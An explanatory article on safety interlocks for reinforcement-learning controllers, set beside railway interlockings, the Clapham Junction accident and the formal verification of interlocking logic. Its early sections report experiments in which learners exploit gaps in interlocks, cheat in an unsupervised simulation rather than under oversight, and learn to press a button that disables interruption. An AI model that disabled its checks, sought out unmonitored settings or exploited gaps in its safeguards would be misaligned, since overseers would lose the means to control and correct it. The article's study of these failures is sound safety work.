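# Hard Interlocks on Learning Agents, and Whether Learners Adapt Around Them

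## What is an interlock, and what changes when the controller learns?

An interlock is a device or layer of software that sits between a controller and the machinery it controls and blocks unsafe commands. Railways have relied on interlocks for more than a century. Suppose a signaller at a junction requests a route that would send one train across the path of another. The signalling system, which railway engineers call an interlocking, checks the request against the position of the points (the movable rails that steer a train from one track to another), the other signals and the trains already on the tracks. It finds a conflict and keeps the signal red, whether the signaller had a good reason for the request or made it by mistake. Simpler interlocks keep a factory press from running until its guard closes, or a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test.

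Since the late 2010s, researchers have put similar layers around controllers that learn by trial and error. One kind is the shield, an interlock that engineers compute from a formal safety rule. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, researchers first devised shields for reactive systems (programs that respond continuously to their surroundings), and the first work on shields for learners appeared in 2018. That work dealt mostly with computer games, and shields have only recently reached robotics and autonomous driving. A learning controller raises a problem that a timetable program does not, because it changes its requests in response to their results, including refusals.

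### What makes something an interlock

An interlock sits on the command path between the controller and the machinery, and every command must pass through it. It checks each command against a fixed rule. The controller cannot rewrite the rule, grant itself an exception or switch the interlock off.

Because the interlock sits on the command path, the action the controller sends can differ from the one that is carried out. The first is the proposed action. The second is the executed action, which is either the proposed action or the interlock's replacement for it. An override occurs when the two differ. The interlock's rule does not depend on the controller's task. In the running example of *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone's task is to deliver parcels, and the rule is that it must never hit a building. The same rule would apply if the drone's task were to take photographs.

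An alarm warns of a dangerous command but doesn't block it. A monitor that reports afterwards gives investigators a record of the accident. A penalty is the closest alternative to an interlock. Engineers who train a controller can lower its score whenever it does something dangerous and hope that it learns to stop, but its dangerous commands still reach the machinery, at least until it has learned not to issue them.

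In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) compared penalising an agent for harmful actions with blocking those actions. They trained agents on three Atari games and defined certain events as catastrophes. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen. A person watched for about four hours and blocked every such move, then a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over. Other agents were penalised but not blocked. The penalty in Pong was 46 points larger than the best score the agents achieved, so no catastrophe could be worth the penalty. The blocked agent caused no catastrophes, but the penalised agents kept causing them at a low rate that did not appear to be heading for zero.

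The reason seems to be that a neural network that keeps learning can forget a lesson it no longer practises. Saunders and colleagues counted how often the blocked Pong agent still proposed the forbidden move, and found about 0.012 attempts per game in ordinary training. The rate was 0.079 when the agent always chose its top-rated move, 0.003 when its learning was frozen, and zero with both changes. So even a well-trained learner may need the block for as long as it keeps learning. Blocking is also easy to combine with penalties, and the blocked agents in this experiment received one for each blocked proposal.

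The person in the first hours of that experiment was not strictly an interlock, because a person applies judgement rather than a fixed rule. Much current work on robots falls outside the definition for the same reason. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several training methods in which a human operator takes over the robot when things go wrong, and proposes giving most of that work to a second program that learns alongside the robot. That program has no fixed rule either, because it keeps learning. Experiments of this kind still bear on interlocks, since in both cases the learner selects one action and something else happens.

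### Reinforcement learning in outline

Reinforcement learning means training a controller by trial and error. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), explains the vocabulary in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, using the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office.

At each time step the learner receives a description of its situation, called the state. For the can robot, the state is only whether the battery is high or low. The learner then picks an action: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go home and recharge. It then receives a number, called the reward, and enters a new state. The robot's reward is 1 for each can, and −3 if the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it.

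The policy is the rule by which the learner picks an action in each state. It may be a small table or a large neural network, and it may leave part of the choice to chance. Training changes the policy so as to raise the return, which in the simplest case is the sum of all rewards in one run of the task, or episode. Where a task has no natural end, researchers usually count later rewards for less, multiplying by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) for each step of delay:

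G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Many algorithms estimate the value of each action in each state, meaning the return to expect after taking it, and favour the actions with the highest estimates. To learn these values, the learner has to try some actions that do not look best at the time. This is called exploration, and it is the main reason to want an interlock during training as well as afterwards.

A Markov decision process is the complete mathematical description of such a task. It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of each next state, the rewards and the factor γ. "Markov" means that the probabilities can depend only on the present state and action. For instance, if the can robot searches on a low battery, the battery holds out with a fixed probability β and runs flat with probability 1 − β, regardless of what the robot did earlier.

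Sutton and Barto treat anything the learner cannot change at will as part of its environment, even a robot's own motors. By this definition, an interlock is part of the environment too.

Suppose an engineer fits the can robot with an interlock that turns "search" into "recharge" whenever the battery is low. Whichever of the two the policy proposes, the robot goes home, earns nothing and comes back with a full battery. If the training data record the proposed action, searching and recharging look equally good, so nothing in training favours the safe proposal. If the data record the executed action, the learner has no experience of searching on a low battery. This minor programming decision can determine how the interlock affects what the robot learns.

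Algorithms also differ in which actions they can learn from. An on-policy algorithm learns from actions chosen by its current policy. An off-policy algorithm can also learn from actions chosen in other ways, usually by earlier versions of its policy, whose experience it stores. Rainbow, the off-policy algorithm that Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, stored its latest 10,000 steps. The distinction matters here because an override adds an action that the current policy did not choose to the training data. Off-policy methods are designed to handle such actions and on-policy methods are not, but this difference does not reliably predict how a given algorithm will respond.

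### Why learning matters

An interlock is only as good as its model of the hazard. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that if the model behind a shield wrongly lists a state as harmless, the shield will not keep the agent out of it. A gap is a hazardous action or situation that the interlock fails to recognise or does not cover.

A fixed controller enters a gap in its interlock only by chance. If it does so once in a million commands, it will probably continue at about that rate next year, provided its surroundings stay the same. This forecast fails for a learner. Exploration may take the learner into the gap once by accident. If that episode's return is higher than usual, training makes the same action slightly more likely, so the learner returns to the gap sooner and gets the higher return again. Using the gap can eventually become its normal way of doing the task. A good safety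 record under an earlier policy is therefore weak evidence that the current policy is safe.

A learner can come to exploit a gap in an interlock without any notion that the interlock exists, but only if exploration can reach the gap and using it increases reward. If the gap brings no extra reward, training does not pull the policy towards it. Training can also work in the engineer's favour, because overrides that lose the learner time or points will push its proposals towards actions that the interlock allows.

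### Four responses

A learner can respond to an interlock in at least four ways. It can ignore the interlock, cooperate with it, come to depend on it, or route around it. These terms describe a policy's behavior and imply nothing about motives.

A learner ignores the interlock if it ends up with the policy it would have learned without one. Leike and colleagues tested this in a small grid representing a warehouse. The robot has to pass through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place until the episode ends. A button off the direct path disables the interruption. The learning algorithm Rainbow ignored the interruptions, as earlier theory had predicted, but only after Leike and colleagues altered their program so that Rainbow learned from the executed action instead of the one it had proposed.

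Cooperation means that the policy learns to propose actions the interlock allows. Overrides become rare, and removing the interlock changes little. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) used a safety filter while training agents to dock a simulated spacecraft. A safety filter is an interlock for continuous controls such as thrust, and this one enforced speed limits. In a three-dimensional version of the task, with a small penalty for each override, the trained agents docked in 89% of trials with the filter on and 92% with it off.

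A policy depends on the interlock if it is safe or successful only while the interlock is active. Hamilton and colleagues saw this in the two-dimensional version among agents trained without the penalty, where 92% docked with the filter on and 34% with it off. Two-dimensional agents trained with the penalty also fell, from 73% to 46%, so the penalty does not account for the whole contrast. A high rate of overrides can be a warning sign. In one experiment in *Learning When to Act* (2026), a learner had to balance a pendulum and could not choose how often to send its commands. The protective layer intervened on 80.6% of steps, so it was doing most of the balancing. The rate alone does not prove dependence, however, because a learner that ignores its interlock may trigger just as many overrides as one that relies on it. Running the policy again with the interlock off, preferably in simulation,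 shows whether it is dependent. A policy may both ignore the interlock and depend on it, because if the reward never counted the hazard, a policy that ignores the interlock will be dangerous without it.

Routing around the interlock takes three forms, and they call for different remedies.

The learner may find a hazard that the interlock does not recognise. In the game Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues counted the loss of a life on the first level as a catastrophe. An agent can score more by dying at the right moment, because it then replays part of an easy level instead of moving on to the next one. The interlock, a classifier, blocked the usual way of dying. After 16 million frames of play, the agent had found another way, which was to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The classifier presumably missed this because that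 position looks unlike the rest of the game.

A learner may also move to where the interlock does not apply. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, let learners choose between doing a job in reality and in a simulation. Both versions had a flaw in the reward that a learner could exploit. In the real job, a supervisor tested the policy for cheating and aborted the run if it cheated. Nobody intervened in the simulation. One algorithm, a variant of the on-policy method Sarsa, chose the simulation and cheated there for a reward of 1. Doing the real job honestly would have earned a reward of 2, so a learner can move away from oversight even when staying would earn it more.

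The last form is disabling the interlock, and the warehouse grid shows why a learner might. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and each step loses 1. According to the step counts in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route takes 8 steps and returns 42, while the detour over the button takes 12 and returns 38. But an interrupted robot keeps losing a point per step until the episode ends, after 100 steps in the original version, so it returns −100. The direct route averages (42 − 100) / 2 = −29, so pressing the button gains 67 points per episode on average. A2C, the on-policy algorithm that Leike and colleagues ran alongside Rainbow, learned to press it. An interlock with such a button does not meet the definition, because the controller can change it, but a real installation may have one without its designers knowing until a learner finds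 it.

Leaving the button alone is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models the same grid as text. One model scored very well on the hidden measure of safety, but it had walked straight into the interruption cell because it mistook the cell for an item to collect.

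## How does a railway interlocking prevent unsafe routes?

A junction with a single set of points can show how a railway interlocking works. Suppose a main line and a branch line run in from the west and merge at the points into one track, which leads east to a station platform. In their normal position the points connect the main line to the platform, and in their reverse position they connect the branch. Signal 1 is on the main line just before the junction, signal 2 is on the branch, and signal 3 is at the far end of the platform.

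A route is a path from one signal to the next. Route 1 runs from signal 1 to signal 3, and route 2 runs from signal 2 to signal 3. The routes conflict because trains using both at once would collide at the points or in the platform.

### The control table

Engineers set out what each route requires in a control table. For this junction it might read:

| Route | Points | Track that must be clear | Signal held at red | Route locked out |
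|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (main line to platform) | Normal | Junction, platform, overlap beyond signal 3 | Signal 2 | 2 |
| 2 (branch to platform) | Reverse | Junction, platform, overlap beyond signal 3 | Signal 1 | 1 |

The overlap is a stretch of track past signal 3 that stays empty in case a train stops late. The table omits the conditions for releasing each lock.

*Railway Signalling Principles* (Pachl, 2021) gives five conditions for a safe route. The points must be in the right position and locked, and they must stay locked while a train has authority to run over them. Conflicting movements must be impossible. The route must be protected from vehicles straying in from the side, and the track must be clear.

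At this junction, the points alone would prevent routes 1 and 2 from being set together, because the points cannot be in both positions at once. They would not be enough if the railway added a route for trains leaving the platform westward along the main line. That route and route 1 both need the points in the normal position, so two trains could meet head-on with the points correctly set for both. The table therefore has to list the conflict between those two routes explicitly.

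Tables grow quickly. Pachl's example, a small junction with five sets of points, has twelve routes, six of which each lock out the other eleven. In his printed table, the row for route 12-A1 lists a conflict with route 11-A1, which does not exist. The entry should presumably be 11-B1, which needs the same points in the same positions and apparently runs the opposite way along the same track. An engineer who copied that row might allow a signaller to set 12-A1 and then 11-B1. Such errors help explain why interlockings are the subject of about two fifths of the studies of mathematical verification on railways, a figure that *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) cites from a survey.

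### From request to release

Under the New South Wales specification *Signalling Control Systems* (Transport for NSW, 2011), a signaller who wants to bring a train into a platform presses one button for the start of the route and another for its end. The interlocking then checks that no conflicting route is set and that the points are either in the normal position or free to move there. If the route is unavailable, the request lapses after about a second and the signaller has to try again later. The system doesn't store requests, so one that the signaller has forgotten cannot take effect when the conflict clears.

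If the route is available, a motor drives the points to their normal position. Detectors check that the points have moved, since a stone may have jammed the blades, and a mechanical lock holds the blades in place. If the motor runs more than three times as long as usual, a timer cuts its power. Signal 1 stays red until the detectors confirm the position of the points.

The interlocking has now locked the route, so the points cannot move and any request for route 2 will fail. If the junction, platform and overlap are clear, signal 1 changes to proceed.

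Signal 1 returns to red as the train passes it, so a following train has to stop. The points stay locked until the whole train has cleared them. In a larger layout, the interlocking can release a route section by section behind the train, so other trains can use the track sooner. Pachl describes two precautions. Each section must be longer than the greatest distance between adjacent axles, because a shorter section could register as empty while the middle of a long carriage was above it. Each section also stays locked until the one before it has been released, so a false reading further along the route cannot free points the train has not reached.

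### The accidents behind the rules

Locking the points under a train keeps them from moving while the train is crossing, which can send the front coaches down one track and the rear coaches down another. Such movement was one of the most frequent causes of railway disasters before the signalling pioneer John Saxby's invention, according to an engineers' obituary of him reproduced in *John Saxby* (Grace's Guide).

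Approach locking keeps a route locked when a signaller cancels it too late for an approaching train to stop. Suppose signal 1 is green and a fast train has almost reached it when the signaller decides to let the branch train go first. If turning signal 1 back to red also freed the points, the signaller could set route 2 and bring the branch train into the fast train's path. With approach locking, signal 1 turns red at once, but route 1 stays locked until the fast train has either passed through or stopped. Many interlockings enforce the wait with a timer. Railways that follow German practice lock the route fully as soon as the signal clears, regardless of how close the train is.

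Flank protection guards against a collision from the side. While a main-line train crosses the junction, signal 2 stays red to hold back anything on the branch. A red signal only works if a driver is there to obey it, and parked wagons can roll away with nobody aboard. Railways therefore fit extra points that divert a stray vehicle, or a derailer, which deliberately throws it off the rails before it reaches the main line. Pachl notes that high-speed lines always use points to protect against parked vehicles and shunting.

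The overlap leaves room for a train to slide past signal 3 if its driver brakes late. Some railways let two routes share part of an overlap, on the assumption that two trains will never overrun their signals at the same time. Sharing allows more traffic but carries a small risk.

Track-occupancy detection prevents a signaller from sending a train into a platform where another is already standing. The usual device is the track circuit, in which a current runs through the rails of one section to a relay (an electrically operated switch) at the far end. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and short the circuit, so the relay loses its current and switches over. Some sections instead use an axle counter, which compares the number of axles entering with the number leaving.

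Track circuits can fail to detect vehicles that do not connect the rails reliably. This happens with some light maintenance vehicles, and with ordinary trains when the rails are rusty or dirty. Most railways therefore require a minimum amount of traffic, typically one train a day. If a day passes without one, the next driver must proceed slowly enough to stop short of any obstruction, unless staff can confirm by other means that the section is clear.

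### Failing towards red

The track circuit also shows how railway engineers design for failure. Current flows through a relay when the track is empty. A train, a broken wire or a dead battery leaves the relay without current, which turns the signal red. If a train switched the current on instead, a broken wire would make an occupied track register as empty.

This is fail-safe design. *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989), the report of a British public inquiry, explains the terms railway engineers use for failures. A right-side failure, such as a fault that turns a signal red, leaves the railway safe, while a wrong-side failure, such as a fault that keeps a signal green, leaves it dangerous.

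Making every failure safe takes more than wiring one relay correctly. A track relay drops when a train passes, but a power cut makes every track relay drop. If the interlocking treated a dropped relay as a sign that a train had gone by, a power cut could release a route in front of a real train. Transport for NSW forbids circuits in which relays dropping during a power cut would be unsafe, and also requires that no relay switch on wrongly when the power returns.

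Computer interlockings need a different method because a faulty processor may send any output. According to Wikipedia's *Solid State Interlocking*, British Rail's first computer interlocking ran its safety functions on three processors and compared their results, so that two could outvote a faulty third.

Right-side failures cause delays, sometimes many. Railways can tolerate them because a stationary train is usually safe. A drone in flight has no equally simple way to stop, so a fail-safe interlock is much harder to design for it.

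### Who requests and who permits

The signaller decides which train should go first, and can cancel a route or hold a train back. According to Transport for NSW, pressing the buttons only requests a route from the "vital" locking, the equipment on which safety depends. The buttons and their circuits are non-vital. Designers must not connect non-vital equipment to vital circuits without special approval, and must give purely non-vital circuits their own power supply. A faulty button could therefore delay trains but should not cause a collision.

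This division let railways automate the signaller's job without automating the safety decision. The Science Museum Group's *Electronic solid state Automatic Route Setting Machine* describes a computer nicknamed "George", which began setting routes from timetable information at Three Bridges, in Sussex, in 1983. A mistake in such a program can hold up a junction or send a train to the wrong platform, but it cannot clear two conflicting routes unless the interlocking is also at fault. The safety argument does not depend on what makes the requests, so in principle a learner could make them.

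A route request corresponds to a learner's proposed action. When an interlocking rejects a request, it usually leaves the signal red and the train waits, but an interlock for a moving robot often has to find a safe replacement action within a fraction of a second.

Staff can work around a refusal by releasing a stuck route or authorising a driver to pass a red signal. Otherwise, a failed track circuit would close a line until somebody repaired it. Railways control these powers with rules, time delays and automatic recording.

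### From levers to software

Early signallers worked points and signals separately, and nothing stopped them from giving a signal that contradicted the points. To prevent this, Saxby patented a frame in 1856 that brought the levers together in a row. According to *Principles of Interlocking*, pulling a points lever in this frame worked the matching signals at the same time, whereas a modern interlocking clears the signal only after the points have finished moving.

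That sequence arrived in Britain in 1859, when a government inspector refused to approve a junction at Willesden, in London, until the railway interlocked it. The engineer Austin Chambers ran a rod from each signal control through holes in a set of metal plates. The levers for the points moved the plates, and a rod could pass only if the holes lined up. Saxby introduced a frame of the modern type in 1860.

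Companies adopted interlocking at their own pace until June 1889, when runaway carriages from an excursion train struck a following train near Armagh, in Ireland. The obvious remedies were better brakes and better spacing between trains, but the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* also gave the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for railways, power to order companies to interlock their points and signals. The Board could also require brakes that apply automatically if the connection along the train breaks, another example of the fail-safe principle. Even the remaining branch lines met the standard within a few years, according to *Signal Boxes* (Minnis, 2016).

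Relay interlockings appeared in the 1920s and dominated the second half of the century. According to Rail Engineer's *Forty years of Solid State Interlocking*, British Rail's computer system first went into service at Dingwall, in Scotland, in 1984, and Leamington Spa was the first place to use it with conventional signals. Nearly all new installations now use computers, but the basic rules have changed little, and an engineer can turn a control table into either relay wiring or software.

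### What an interlocking cannot prevent

An interlocking controls the signal but not the train, so a driver who misses a red signal can still run into the junction. The overlap, a length of track kept clear beyond the signal, helps only if the train stops within it.

British railways long relied on a warning system in the cab. As Hidden describes it, a bell sounds when the next signal is green, and a horn sounds when it is yellow or red. The driver must cancel the horn, or the brakes come on automatically. Once the driver has cancelled it, nothing in the system stops the train from passing a red signal. The horn is the same for yellow and red, so a driver on a busy line may cancel it many times a day without needing to stop.

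Automatic train protection closes most of this gap. It sends the limits of the train's authority from the track to the train and applies the brakes if the driver exceeds them. It is in effect a second interlock, between the driver and the train. British Rail had decided to introduce it shortly before the Clapham Junction accident. The transport secretary told Parliament that the railway had been considering a ten-year programme and that Hidden wanted it done in five (Hansard, 1989).

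Train protection would probably not have prevented the accident at Clapham Junction, because the signal was wrong. On the morning of 12 December 1988, a crowded commuter train rounded a curve in south London, ran into the back of a stationary train, and then struck an empty train on the next track. Thirty-five people died and nearly 500 were injured. Every signal the driver passed had shown proceed, including the new signal WF138, which should have been red to protect the stationary train. A protection system that took its information from WF138 would also have let the train proceed.

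WF138 was an automatic signal on plain track, with no points to protect, but it relied on track circuits and relays like those at a junction. Technicians brought it into use on 27 November as part of a large resignalling scheme. They disconnected an old wire at one end only and left that end loose beside its old terminal, when they should have removed the wire. The fault went unnoticed through two weeks of normal running, until more work in the relay room on 11 December moved the wire and it touched the terminal. Current could then bypass the relay that was supposed to cut it off, so a train standing beyond the signal no longer turned it red.

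The wire had opened a gap, in the sense used for learners. The design was correct, but the wire was not on the wiring diagram, so even a flawless proof of the diagram would have missed it. A routine check of the finished wiring could have found the fault, but nobody carried one out. The opposition spokesman John Prescott told Parliament that a third of the signalling staff on the project had not had a day off for 13 weeks.

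Hidden made 93 recommendations, many about how the railway organised, supervised and tested such work. Three decades later, RAIB, the British rail accident investigator, found similar factors behind a collision at Waterloo, the London terminus that the resignalling had served. In *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018), RAIB warned that the industry might be forgetting the lessons of Clapham.

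## What does a proof of an interlocking establish?

Engineers traditionally test an interlocking by running it through a list of scenarios on a rig that simulates the railway. If nobody lists a dangerous combination of events, it can remain undetected when the interlocking enters service. A proof, which engineers call formal verification, covers every possible sequence of requests and train movements, but only in a mathematical model of the interlocking, which can differ from the installed equipment.

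### The junction as a state machine

A state machine consists of a set of states, one or more starting states, and rules for moving from one state to the next. Computer interlockings fit this description well. In *Verification of solid state interlocking programs*, James, Lawrence and colleagues describe programs that loop indefinitely, reading the inputs, computing new outputs from the inputs and the previous state, and sending them to the track.

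Four variables are enough for a simplified version of the junction with routes 1 and 2. L₁ and L₂ are true when route 1 and route 2 are locked. P is the position of the points, normal or reverse. T is true when a train is on the junction track. Each variable has two values, so there are 2⁴ = 16 states. At the start no route is locked, the track is clear and the points are normal. Four kinds of event can change the state:

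| Event | Possible when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a route | Neither route is locked | The points move to the position the route needs, and the route locks |
| Train enters the junction | Its route is locked and the track is clear | The track becomes occupied |
| Train leaves the junction | The track is occupied | The track becomes clear |
| Release of a route | The route is locked and the track is clear | The route unlocks |

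A request at any other time changes nothing. Release includes cancellation by the signaller and the normal release behind a train. The model leaves out the platform, the overlap and the signal's return to red, and its points move instantly.

A state is reachable if some sequence of events leads to it from the start. Only six of the 16 states are reachable. With no route locked, the track is clear and the points may lie either way. The points are normal when route 1 is locked and reverse when route 2 is locked, and in both cases the track may be clear or occupied.

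Two safety properties for this junction are:

- Conflict property: ¬(L₁ ∧ L₂). The two routes are never locked together.
- Points property: if T, then P′ = P. Here P′ is the position after the event, so the points never move under a train.

To verify the interlocking is to show that both properties hold in every reachable state, for every event that can happen there.

### A proof by induction

Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* that a British interlocking has around 2²⁰⁰⁰ potentially reachable states, far too many for any computer to list. Induction can prove that a property holds in every reachable state without listing them. The proof first shows that the property holds at the start, then that no event can break it if it held before the event.

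The conflict property passes immediately. No route is locked at the start, and only a request can lock one. A request succeeds only when neither route is locked, so exactly one is locked afterwards.

The points property fails. Only a request moves the points, but suppose a train is standing on the junction while neither route is locked and the points are normal. A request for route 2 would succeed and move the points under the train.

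A train can never be on the junction's points with no route locked, because a train enters only on a locked route and the route cannot unlock until the train has left. But the induction step has to consider every state that the facts proved so far do not exclude, reachable or not, and those facts do not exclude this one.

The remedy is to prove the missing fact first. An invariant is a statement that holds in every reachable state, and the one needed here is that an occupied junction always has a locked route:

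T → (L₁ ∨ L₂)

No event can break the invariant that the route is locked whenever the track is occupied. The invariant holds at the start because the track is clear. A request can only add a lock. A train can enter only on a route that is already locked, and the route stays locked as it enters. When a train leaves, the track becomes clear, so no lock is required. A lock is released only while the track is clear, and releasing it leaves the track clear.

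The points property now follows. The points move only when neither route is locked, and by the invariant the junction is then clear.

Proofs of real interlockings need many such supporting facts, partly because of how engineers wrote the programs. Iliasov and colleagues explain that programmers saved scarce processing power by testing one condition and inferring others from it. For example, where several sets of points always move together, the program may check only that the last section of route locking them is free. The earlier sections must then be free too, since they lock at the same time and release sooner, and a proof has to supply that reasoning. In a different design, even the conflict property can need a supporting fact. *Towards the verification of a generic interlocking logic* (2024) could prove it by induction only after adding the invariant that an active route never contains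 a track section marked as free.

James and colleagues ran into this problem when they checked 109 safety conditions on a small interlocking in use on the London Underground, with about 600 variables. The tool proved 54 of the conditions and produced counterexamples to the other 55, all of them false alarms. Removing the false alarms took about a hundred added invariants. Some were mathematical facts like the one above, which a tool can prove. Others were assumptions about the equipment, such as that a three-way switch cannot be in two positions at once, and proofs that use them hold only if they are true. James and colleagues point out that wet leaves could connect two of the switch's contacts and make such an assumption false.

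### Searching by computer

Model checking is the most common way to verify an interlocking automatically. A program explores the states of the model and either confirms that a property holds or returns a counterexample, a sequence of events that ends in a violation. Winter and Robinson (2002), in *Modelling Large Railway Interlockings and Model Checking Small Ones*, applied it to control tables from Queensland Rail. Their model included trains as well as signals and points, so they could directly express the properties that two trains never occupy the same track section and that points never move under a train.

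They tested the method by deliberately deleting one track section from the entry that keeps opposing routes locked, after removing a redundant check that would have hidden the error. In less than 20 minutes the model checker found a sequence of 26 states that ended with two trains meeting head-on. Confirming that a table has no such error takes longer, because the program can't stop at the first violation. The full layout at Helensvale, with 24 routes and four sets of points, needed more memory than their computer had.

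Each added two-valued variable doubles the number of possible states, so 40 variables give about a trillion. This growth is called the state explosion. Two separate halves with 20 variables each give only about two million states in total, which is why dividing a layout is appealing. Winter and Robinson cut Helensvale into three overlapping pieces, so that every route and its opposing route lay wholly inside at least one, and checked each piece within an hour. They justified the cuts on the grounds that railway engineers divide layouts in the same way. Haxthausen and Fantechi (2023), in *Compositional Verification of Railway Interlocking Systems*, proved that under their own method of division, the whole network is safe if each fragment is safe. Fantechi, Macedo and Haxthausen (2016), in *Compositional verification of multi-station interlocking systems*, found that for a line of stations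 joined by plain track, the total effort is the sum of the efforts for the parts.

Other methods avoid exploring states one by one. One uses a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values of true-or-false variables that make a formula true. For an induction proof, engineers use the solver to search for a state in which the property holds and an event after which it doesn't. If no such pair exists, the induction step is proved. On the London program, this check took 0.71 seconds for the condition that no points receive commands to go both ways at once.

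The same solver can search for a violation within a fixed number of cycles from the start, which is called bounded model checking. This method is good at finding errors, but by itself it can't rule out violations in later cycles. James and colleagues used it to check the same London condition for 1,000 cycles before memory ran out.

A method called k-induction combines the two. It assumes that the property has held for several steps in a row, which makes false alarms less likely. At the junction, one extra step would be enough to prove the points property without the hand-written invariant, because no event leads into the state with a train on the points and no route locked. *Formal modelling and verification of interlocking systems featuring sequential release* (2017) used this combination to verify models of railway networks of industrial size. However, k-induction never finished on the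 London condition that plain induction settled in under a second.

In the B method, programmers construct the proof as they write the software. They begin with an abstract specification and refine it towards code, proving at each stage that the more detailed version still meets the earlier one. ter Beek and colleagues describe its use for the driverless Line 14 of the Paris metro. The software there is for train protection, not interlocking, but it shows how large such a proof can be. It had over 115,000 lines in B and 27,800 statements to prove, of which people had to prove about 8% by hand. The proofs replaced tests of individual safety-critical components, but the assembled system was still tested.

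### What industry has verified

Iliasov and colleagues report the largest set of results on working railways. Their tool, SafeCap, reads the program and track plan that signalling engineers have already produced and checks them by induction. By 2021 it had verified 26 British interlockings, 20 of them for live projects. A typical check pairs each of about 50 invariants with each of about 10,000 possible state changes, which gives about half a million small statements to prove. This is manageable because the number of statements grows with the size of the program, not with the number of states. The longest of three recent runs took 265 seconds and covered 190 routes and 64 sets of points.

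In trials, SafeCap found errors that engineers had planted and genuine errors in data that was not in service. SYSTRA's *SafeCap*, an account by the engineering firm that helped develop the tool, describes some errors the tool can find as capable of causing serious accidents if they reached a working railway. The tool also reported vulnerabilities, which are violations that another part of the program happens to prevent. A later change to that part could expose the violation, and testing the current program would not reveal this risk.

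SafeCap was still supplementing manual checks and tests in 2021. But ter Beek and colleagues reported in July 2026 that the Paris transport operator RATP, the French national railway SNCF and the manufacturers Alstom and Siemens now routinely use model checking on interlockings. The newest European standard for railway software, EN 50716, strongly recommends formal proof at all four safety levels, whereas its predecessor did so mainly for the upper two.

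This record probably makes the methods look better than they are. Tool developers wrote much of the literature. Ter Beek and colleagues know of no published account of a railway project where formal methods substantially failed, although they suspect that such projects exist. They found only one monetary cost-benefit analysis, which put the benefits at five times the cost. The evidence that the tools find real errors is stronger than the evidence on how many accidents they prevent.

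### What the proof takes for granted

Each assumption behind the junction proof has a counterpart on a real railway.

The layout data must be correct. *Why does it fail?* (2026) describes how engineers state a safety condition once in general terms, then combine it with a description of a particular layout and a model of its interlocking. If the description is wrong, the proof can still be valid, but it doesn't apply to the actual railway. In December 2019, a French high-speed train crossed a set of points at La Milesse at 165 km/h, where the limit was 100. ter Beek and colleagues report that the train control system displayed a limit of 170 because of an error in its configuration data, which earlier checks had missed. Engineers can also verify the data. In one trial at Siemens, a checking tool found four errors in a data set where the testers expected three.

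The junction proof assumes that train detection is accurate, because it uses one variable, T, to mean both that a train is on the track and that the track circuit has registered one. If rust on the rails prevents the circuit from registering a train, the interlocking releases the route because the track appears clear, and the next request moves the points under the train. Lukács and Bartha (2024), in *Verification of Railway Control Systems Using Model Checking and CTL*, modelled a detector that reports a fault when it registers a train for an impossibly short or long time. Such checks catch some false readings, but they can't catch a train that the detector never registers, because there is no duration to check.

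The proof applies to the installed system only if that system matches the model. SafeCap verifies how the program computes its response to its inputs, so separate safety arguments have to cover the hardware and the wiring to the track. For example, if the plan shows two sets of points moving together, they must actually be wired to do so.

The proof assumes that trains obey signals, because in the table of events a train enters only when its route is locked. If a driver passes a red signal, a train can be on the junction with no route locked, which is the state the invariant excluded. The interlocking could test whether the track is occupied before moving the points, and SafeCap checks for such a test. This would keep the points from moving under the overrunning train, but the train could still hit another one.

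Finally, the properties must rule out the hazard. An interlocking that locked routes correctly but never moved its points would satisfy both the conflict property and the points property, yet it would send branch trains through points set for the main line. The junction also needs a property that a locked route has its points in the right position, and the proof would not have revealed that this property was missing. None of these properties requires the trains to move, so an interlocking that refused every request would satisfy them all. Ter Beek and colleagues note that automatic route-requesting systems can deadlock.

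Researchers disagree about how directly a proved property should rule out the hazard. Iliasov and colleagues consider it "almost hopeless" to prove that collisions are impossible in the strictest sense, because drivers misjudge their braking and railways sometimes deliberately let two trains share a platform. They instead prove that an interlocking follows 55 established signalling principles, and rely on long experience to show that those principles keep trains safe. Winter and Robinson proved that trains cannot collide, but only for simplified trains that move at constant speed and always stop at red. They also left out approach locking, which exists because real trains need distance to stop.

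### Why the proof covers a learner

The table of events puts no condition on who sends a request, when or why. In Winter and Robinson's model, too, the signaller's request can take any value at any step. Taylor, Iliasov and colleagues (2019) note in *Driving Efficiency & Resilience to Human Error* that railways first installed interlockings to protect against mistakes by signallers, so a proof that assumed sensible requests would not cover those mistakes.

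A learner's policy, however complicated, produces some sequence of requests. The states it can reach are therefore among those that unrestricted requests can reach:

Reach(policy) ⊆ Reach(all requests)

A property that holds throughout the larger set also holds throughout the smaller one. Training may change the policy every minute, but the new policy's states still lie inside the larger set. The proof doesn't depend on how likely a sequence is, so it needs no information about the learner's reward, memory or algorithm.

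The argument holds only if the model places no restrictions on requests. If an engineer dismisses a counterexample because no signaller would cancel a route five times in a minute, the proof then relies on an assumption about signallers that a learner may well violate. The learner must also influence the system only through requests. If it also drives the trains, the assumption that trains obey signals becomes an assumption about the learner. If it can use the staff procedure for releasing a stuck route, the model should include that procedure as another unrestricted input.

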